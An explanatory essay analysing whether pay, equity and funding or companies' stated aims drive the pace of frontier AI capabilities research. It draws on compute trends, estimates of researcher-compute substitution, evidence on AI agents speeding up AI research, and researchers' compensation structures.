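# How organisational incentives and hiring shape the pace of AI capabilities research

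## What the question is and how the pace of research is measured

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, rather than to make them safer. A few companies do most of it, and people commonly explain their pace in one of two ways. The first is that the companies respond to incentives: pay, shares, investors' money and the threat of losing customers to a rival. The second is that they are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did (companies usually say "AGI" or "superintelligence"), and the money is a means to it. Anyone who wants to slow the research, speed it up or forecast it needs to know which explanation is right, because cutting the rewards would have little effect on people who would work at the same rate without them, and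 people who changed their minds about the goal would have little effect in a company whose investors would replace them.

### The labs and their work

Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, train models that are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored about 157. An OpenAI system first passed that level in March, according to Epoch AI's table of models.

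Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic and OpenAI have small workforces for companies of their size. Epoch AI estimated in *The finances of AI* in May 2026 that Anthropic earned roughly $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million.

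Researchers test new ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a new source of training data, on small models first, then try the ones that work on larger models. A few of the ideas that succeed go into a final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a finished model. Engineers keep tens of thousands of chips busy throughout. The computing power used for the trials, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers, is called research compute, and the amount of it can determine which ideas researchers find. For some years, labs divided their computing budgets badly between the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this mistake lasted until 2022 partly because exposing it took a series of very large training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also each spend billions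 of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Four ways to measure pace

Pace here means how much the best available capability rises, or the cost of a given capability falls, each year. Nobody has a single good measure of it.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to count. For leading language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The same page reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year. These multiply to 5.2, which roughly accounts for the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending, though this estimate is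 rough because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

Compute is an input, though, and a lab can use a great deal of it with little effect. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each one's score on a broad knowledge test to its training compute, its release period and the company that made it. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, which fits the view that money sets the pace. But the best model in their last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and a little over five months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which took less training compute and scored about 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put its effort into the later stages of training. The finding by Mertens and colleagues may therefore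 describe a period that was ending around March 2025, when their data stop.

Gains like GPT-5's belong under algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less training compute a given capability needs than it did a year earlier. If efficiency triples while compute grows fivefold, "effective compute" has grown fifteenfold. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts about 20 times over the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself and found that the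 yearly efficiency gain accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

Progress is hard to measure partly because labs rarely disclose how much compute they used. A deeper problem is that some of the measured gain may not come from new ideas. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. In a small training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At thirty times that scale, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continues to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10<sup>18</sup>. A lab that adopted the transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and bought more chips every year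 would therefore still have recorded rapid "algorithmic" progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further, arguing that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the correction of 2022, come to less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. Its author acknowledges never having trained a language model, but the worked example is useful. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a hobbyist-scale program now matches it on one set of tests for $73. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The total is about 2.5 times a year, including hardware, well short of the tenfold guess. However, GPT-2 is a very old target, and the example leaves out most of what labs have learned about the later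 stages of training.

These disputes bear directly on incentives. If efficiency gains come mostly from a steady supply of new ideas, the people who have those ideas matter a great deal, and so does whatever motivates them. If the gains come mostly from running a few old ideas at larger scale and paying experts to write training data, money can buy them more or less directly. The compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached seems to fall by a factor of several each year, but it is much less clear how much of that fall comes from researchers' ingenuity.

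A third measure is the price a customer pays for a fixed level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3-mini, released at the end of January 2025, could score 75% on a hard multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

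Prices also reflect business decisions. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a performance level is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than research. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove such effects by looking only at models that anyone may download and run, and also adjusted for falling hardware costs. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

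The measured fall in prices also depends on what the customer is buying. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from some 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, which is fast by ordinary standards but far less than 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and the extra text cancels out the savings from the lower rate. When Zhu dropped the tests that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed but the estimated rate of decline changed a lot, so tests that rank models reliably can still give the wrong rate.

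The most direct approach is to follow the best score over time. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. The older line rises 6 points a year and the newer one 14, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 falls almost exactly on the newer line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that this length has doubled every four to seven months.

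Points on an index have no natural meaning, and tests cover what is easy to mark. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that none of the models, including the top two on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the staff would expect of an employee. The index is still the best single guide to whether the frontier sped up or slowed down, but it is a poor guide to how useful the resulting models are.

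### Telling incentives from aims

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on what a person or company does. For a lab's employees, much of the incentive is equity, which is pay in company shares. Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own those shares, and those who leave early give some of them up. A tender offer is an arranged sale of a private company's shares by employees to investors, which gives the employees cash without waiting for a stock market listing. The company has its own incentives, chiefly funding, revenue and market share.

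A stated aim is the goal that a company or its leaders say they pursue. They may not mean it, or they may mean it but still do only what they would have done for the money anyway.

A lab that wanted only profit and a lab that wanted only to build transformative AI would make mostly the same choices. Both would hire the best researchers they could find, the first because better models sell and the second because those researchers would bring its goal nearer. Both would need billions of dollars for chips, so they would seek investors and paying customers. Both would also hurry when a rival got close, a pressure that formal models of racing try to capture. An outsider with access to their accounts and job advertisements might not be able to tell them apart for years. They would differ only over unusual choices, such as whether to pursue a line of research with no product in sight, or a product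 that would sell well but teach the researchers nothing.

Two questions help separate the effect of incentives on the pace of research from the effect of a company's aim. The first is whether the same people, with the same beliefs, would have made the same advances with half the equity or a tenth of the funding. The second is whether a company with the same investors, pay and rivals would have moved more slowly if it had only wanted to sell good software. Incentives set the pace if it would differ only in the first case, and the aim sets it if it would differ only in the second.

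In most cases, taking away either the money or the goal would probably change a lab's pace. But a lab might work at full speed for either one alone. Taking away one would then change nothing, though taking away both would stop the work. So if a pay cut had no effect, that would show only that something else was enough to keep the work at full speed, not that pay is irrelevant.

The comparisons are also hard to run cleanly because changing the pay changes who applies. Some of the new applicants have different beliefs, so the aim does not stay fixed. The answer for one lab also may not hold for the field. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, Anthropic's own research would suffer, but the best available capability might rise nearly as fast as before.

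### From money to capability

Any incentive or aim can change the pace of research only by affecting some part of the same cycle. Companies spend money on computing power and people, and managers divide both among experiments, final training runs and customers. Experiments yield improvements, and better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and people.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw systems like this as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities. For example, with invented numbers, if 1% more money buys 0.8% more research compute, and 1% more research compute speeds up improvement by 0.4%, then 1% more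 money speeds up improvement by 0.32%. One low elasticity is enough to make a large reward produce a small effect. Estimates of how much an added researcher contributes differ considerably.

The causal links can weaken over time. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole because, as Epoch AI points out, most of the world's AI chips are still used by others. Once the top labs hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips, and an extra billion dollars spent by one lab may mostly take chips away from another.

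The graph also has a newer direct link from capability to research, because models now do some of the research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising. On that estimate, continued acceleration still depends on outside money, so the people who supply it still have some influence over the pace.

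How the labs divide that money is largely hidden. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns include the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI models as research assistants, and how fast efficiency improves inside the labs. Outsiders can see much of what goes into the labs and what comes out, but they mostly have to infer the managers' decisions in between, where a stated aim would have the most room to make a difference.

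## How much extra researchers speed up progress

The researchers a lab attracts with higher pay and better recruiting may not speed up its research much. A lab with a fixed number of chips may already have more ideas than it can test, in which case another researcher mostly adds to the backlog. How much a new hire adds depends largely on how well researchers can substitute for computing power, and there is limited evidence on that.

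### A formula for AI research

Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research:

dA/dt = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which that quality improves. K is research compute, L is labour (the number of researchers), and F combines the two into a single measure of research effort. θ is a constant for overall productivity. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects present progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ reflects how much effort is lost to duplication when people work in parallel. If λ is 1, its maximum, doubling research effort doubles the speed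 of improvement. If λ is lower, doubling effort achieves less because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

The two inputs combine like this:

F(K, L) = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0, people and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, where extra drivers achieve nothing without extra taxis. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>, and adding staff always helps, though each addition helps less than the last. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, the amount of compute limits research effort, however many people the lab hires.

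### Four labs and 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu had to infer σ from labs' past choices, although an experiment that gave randomly chosen teams more people or more chips would measure it more cleanly. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per person, and in the formula σ determines how much more. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

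One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58. At that value, labs use about 2.6% more compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, which makes the two strong substitutes.

Techniques that work in a small model often fail in a large one, so researchers need to test them at something near full scale, which takes more compute as the best models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ using research compute divided by the compute of the lab's training runs, which is roughly the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

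The estimates diverge because they depend on whether they use the price of a unit of compute or the price of a near-frontier experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and labs bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as happens when buyers can substitute one input for another. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Labs kept paying for experiments instead of shifting money to staff, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

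Neither estimate deserves much trust, because the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, because it drops out when they take logarithms, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the two sources may define research differently.

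The assumption most weakens the version with near-frontier experiments, because it makes the number of experiments the same every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit was guaranteed in advance. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. But it would probably have changed σ either way, because their research compute is just training compute divided by three.

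The headcounts also include operations and product staff. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind and OpenAI's early years, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. When they used only the years from 2020, the raw-compute estimate dropped from 2.58 to 1.49. When they priced compute differently, it dropped to 0.89, which would make people and compute complements, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in the checks they report, but its standard error is 0.42 once they allow for errors in the data, so a true value of 0.7 would not be very surprising.

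Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems right. As an easy improvement, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Ten times the staff

The gain from hiring depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Suppose the two have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and a lab starts with one unit of each. It then increases its research staff tenfold, with new researchers as good as the first ones, and keeps its compute fixed. If σ is 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61. Ten to that power is 4.1, the average of 4.1 and 1 is 2.55, and raising 2.55 to the power 1/0.61 gives 4.6 times the original research effort. If σ is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten, and if σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all.

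The penalty for parallel work, set by λ, then reduces the effect on the speed of progress. Forecasters who debate these models treat a λ of 0.4 as about the harshest plausible value. A λ of 0.7 is a milder penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort | Speed of progress, λ = 0.7 | Speed of progress, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 2.9× | 1.8× |
| 1.49 | 3.9× | 2.6× | 1.7× |
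| 1 | 3.2× | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

σ values of 1.49 and 0.89 fall on opposite sides of the line between substitutes and complements, but the difference matters little to this lab. At 0.89, research effort has a ceiling, but it is more than 300 times the starting level, and no lab will reach it by hiring. For recruitment, the important question is whether σ is close to zero. With the harsher penalty, even ten times the staff never quite doubles the speed of progress.

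The faster pace also fades if ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from rough historical figures, that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which implies that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. On that assumption, a lab that permanently doubled its research effort would speed up for a while, then return to its old growth rate with algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At threefold growth a year, that is a lead of just under eight months. Ten times the staff, with σ at 1, would give a lead of about a year. A lab that wants to stay faster therefore has to keep expanding.

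All of this assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that, if they were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people would believe that, and the large differences in pay between researchers suggest that labs don't either. The table could therefore understate the effect of hiring a few exceptional researchers and overstate the effect of hiring many ordinary ones.

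### Hardware and simultaneous discovery

Hiring may matter less than any of these figures suggest, because cheaper hardware makes discoveries possible and someone then makes them, no matter who has been hired. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) make the statistical case for this in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. Over about five decades, the stock of computing power in the United States doubled roughly every two years, while the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. A production function with σ equal to 1 and an exponent of 0.2 on compute connects the two rates, since five doublings of compute then produce one doubling of output. Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.2 from the 2017 accounts of American research and development firms, which paid about 80% of the value they added to their employees, rather than choosing it to fit the curve. They conclude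 that Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, has been the dominant force in AI progress.

If compute has an exponent of 0.2 in the model, labour has an exponent of 0.8, so 10% more compute raises output by about 2% and 10% more researchers raise it by about 8%. Hardware contributed most to past progress because it grew so much, which is no reason to think that an extra researcher contributes little. Frontier labs are unusual because their staff has grown almost as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that it grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

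For a frontier lab, though, an exponent of 0.8 is probably too high. It rests on the rule that a cost-minimising company spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule and cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. That implies an exponent of about one third, at which ten times the staff yields 2.2 times the research effort, compared with 6.3 times at 0.8. The long-run model also fits AI benchmarks, where performance doubled every two and a half to three years, less well than it fits papers and patents. This may be because Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI received a constant share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to that share, rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

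The other part of the case is historical. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues in its essay *The future of AI is already written* that technologies arrive when the groundwork is ready. One of its examples is the aluminium smelting process that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886, which the world would have had even if one of them had not found it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar episode in AI, in which several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them using several times less training compute. Those labs already knew that the approach worked, so the episode is better evidence of fast copying than of independent discovery.

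In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects Mechanize's conclusion and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. Even if every discovery is inevitable, it does not follow that its date is fixed. Suppose two people are looking for the same result, success comes at random, and either of them alone would need a year on average. Together they will find it in six months on average. Losing one of them delays the result by an average of six months, even though it is still certain to come. Simultaneous discovery suggests that λ is below 1, because some of the work is wasted, but it does not show that λ is zero.

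Epoch AI's comparison of rich and poor labs gives a rough check on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Epoch concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not keep up by doing cleverer research. If σ were 2.58, with equal weights on researchers and compute, such a company could match a leader's research effort by employing two and a half times as many people. That should be affordable, since DeepSeek pays its early-career researchers about half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, even after adjusting for living costs. The poorer labs remain behind, which is some evidence against so high a value, though their lack of compute for final training runs may also explain the gap.

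### The "slow corporations" argument

Since 2025, people who forecast AI progress have argued over a thought experiment called "slow corporations", which compares three imaginary companies. Each uses the same total computing, equal to ten million years on a single H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip), but the companies differ in how much thinking humans or AIs contribute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
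|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a frontier lab | A frontier lab that has expanded fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a single year at a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Most readers expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp despite its chips. One guess, offered with the thought experiment, is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. But the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp adds labour on a similar or larger scale. Anyone who thinks that losing so much labour would cripple a lab, but that gaining as much would hardly help, has to believe that today's labs happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops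 being useful. The best guess offered with the experiment is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

One critic answered that SlowCorp fails instead because it has no methods for using its 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to complete a normal training run, which takes more than a week. A company that had always worked under such limits would have built very different tools, such as automated searches over thousands of settings and training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than a real lab, but nobody can say by how much, and the intuition behind the argument becomes much weaker.

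Critics also doubt the gains from adding researchers. A thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. AutomatedCorp also has only 200,000 chips, which would severely limit its research if it had to test ideas near full scale. Defenders can reply that it could aim for smaller models and run many tests near that size, and that many techniques discovered at small scale, including the transformer, have kept working as compute increased enormously.

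The argument is weaker evidence about recruitment than it may appear. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and a fiftieth of the time, so its shortage of labour comes mostly from having less time. Labs can hire more people, and sometimes better ones, but they cannot hire people who think 50 times as fast. Someone could accept the argument and still think that doubling a lab's human staff would do little.

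### AI agents and the value of a human hire

Labs can now add research labour by using AI as well as by hiring. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, also cite two sets of self-reported gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that its own staff put the gain at about fourfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people tend to overestimate how much their tools help them.

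Even if staff became four times as productive, progress would not be four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which doubts the self-reports, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed. If the observed gain was the fourfold one, Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. That corresponds to an elasticity of progress with respect to productivity of about 0.19, close to the more pessimistic entries in the table of tenfold hiring.

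Later evidence is hard to reconcile with so low a figure. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the comparison period given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes mattered more in late 2025.

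The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Most of the tests had clear right answers, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nonetheless reads the result as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, although Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

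Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone brought progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is 0.19, that speed-up would require employees to be about 17 times as productive. Surveys from earlier in the year found far smaller gains. Either productivity rose very quickly over the summer, or labour matters more than Anthropic had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

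Whether AI agents make a human researcher more or less valuable depends on how the two combine. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can fully replace a researcher, a lab's research workforce is its human headcount plus the number of AI copies it can run. Hiring a person then adds as much as running one more copy, and each hire matters less as the number of copies grows.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that progress on one task is a poor substitute for progress on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Suppose a lab's agents supply nine times as much labour as its human staff. Before AI can do any of the tasks, one more researcher adds one researcher's worth of output. When AI can do half the tasks, one more researcher adds 3.4 times that much, because agents have made progress on those tasks plentiful and the human-only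 tasks now limit overall progress. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, an extra researcher again adds only one researcher's worth, because people and agents now do some of the same tasks, and the lab's output is ten times what it was before AI could do any. Hiring 10% more people would therefore raise research output by about 8% at the halfway stage, but by 1% at the 90% stage.

So agents can make recruitment more important for a time before they make it nearly irrelevant. It is unclear which stage the labs have reached. Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model. If progress is limited by tests near full scale, adding agents or researchers won't speed it up much, because both need the same chips.

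The agents' contribution could also start to compound. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional people or chips. Whitfill and Wu are more doubtful if compute and labour are complements. They argue that such acceleration would then require φ to be above 1, in which case a fixed human staff could have started it without AI. Critics reply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for agents, so the same chips can do more each year. This answers the objection only if labs keep their experiments small. If they use the saved compute for larger models, as they have in the past, a near-frontier experiment takes the same share of their research compute as before.

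Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless labs deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

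## How researchers are paid and what the pay rewards

Labs still pay as though individual researchers matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts ordinary research pay at a frontier lab at around $1 million a year and pay for the most sought-after researchers at more than $30 million, compared with about $50,000 for a university postdoc. Much of the labs' pay comes as company shares, on terms that reward several kinds of behaviour besides working faster.

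### The parts of a package

A researcher earns the same salary whether or not this month's experiment worked. The salary rewards coming to work and satisfying a manager, and it leaves some room to try things that will probably fail. A bonus that depends on results reduces that room.

Shares usually make up the largest part of a researcher's pay. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years. Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million of shares that vest evenly over that period. Leaving after one year means giving up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled in the meantime. Vesting therefore rewards researchers for staying, whatever they have contributed, and the reward is strongest at the companies whose value is rising fastest.

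Many schedules also have a "cliff", an opening period in which nothing vests. A researcher dismissed before this period ends gets no shares, which is a reason to start with projects that are likely to succeed. OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the company wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their first shares.

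Retention grants reward a lab's existing staff for staying. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, in quarterly instalments over two years, and that the most sought-after would get millions of dollars each. Such grants also reward having other job options, so researchers gain from doing work that rivals notice. The grants may not keep researchers for long. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

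Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at the valuation of its latest $30 billion funding round. Employees offered so few shares that several investors got fewer than they wanted, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares* gives Bloomberg's explanation, that current and former employees wanted to keep more of their stock until the company went public. Keeping the stock was a bet that its price would rise, and it is weak evidence of loyalty because people who resign generally keep the shares that have already vested.

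After a public listing, employees can sell shares on the stock market, though usually not all at once. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its directors (other than founders), officers, consultants and current and former employees could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the company capped those sales at 10% of what the group held under its sale restrictions. More shares, including other holders', become available on four dates over the following 76 days, and another 1.7 billion after the company reports its 2026 results. Former employees face restrictions too, so the schedule does not itself reward staying, but it gives everyone who plans to sell a reason to want a high share price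 on particular dates over the next year.

Anthropic's pay package has two less common features. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of shares for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations to charity.

### What the published figures include

Anthropic reported $1.7 billion of employee compensation for the third quarter of 2026 in its updated prospectus. Kabir divides this by the number of employees and gets $106,920 each per month, or close to $1.3 million a year. This is the company's average cost per employee, which can differ greatly from what a researcher earns.

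Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, breaks the total down into $1.1 billion of share awards and about $600 million of salaries, bonuses, benefits and employer payroll taxes. Per employee, shares cost about $69,000 a month and the rest about $38,000. These averages cover all 5,300 employees, including people in sales, law and recruitment, whose pay may be very different from a researcher's.

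The division also uses the number of employees on the last day of the quarter, which was higher than the quarter's average because the company was growing fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, the average over the quarter was nearer 4,700, and the monthly cost per employee was about $120,000. On the same assumption, the monthly cost per employee in the first half of the year was about $160,000, because Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on a much smaller staff. A drop that large within a few months probably reflects accounting and the mix of new hires more than pay cuts.

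Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the third-quarter figures are unaudited. Rijo also reports a separate $2.0 billion charge for the donation-matching programme. The $1.7 billion compensation figure cannot include this charge, because the charge is larger.

The biggest gap between a company's reported cost and the employee's reward comes from how companies account for shares. American rules generally value an award on the day the company grants it and spread that cost over the vesting period. If the share price rises tenfold, the award is worth ten times as much to the employee, but the reported cost stays the same. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At its offering price of $83 a share, the 13.4 billion shares MarketWatch counts after the listing were worth $1.1 trillion. An award from early 2025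 therefore appears in the 2026 accounts at a small fraction of its current value.

The sale restrictions give a rough idea of how much employees have at stake. If the 315 million shares that MarketWatch reports are the full 10% allowance, staff, former staff and the others in that group hold about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares. At $83 each, they are worth roughly $260 billion, more than 50 times the compensation Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. The exercise price of any options would reduce this somewhat, and people who joined early must own much more than recent recruits. Still, for many employees a 5% change in the share price probably matters more than next year's salary.

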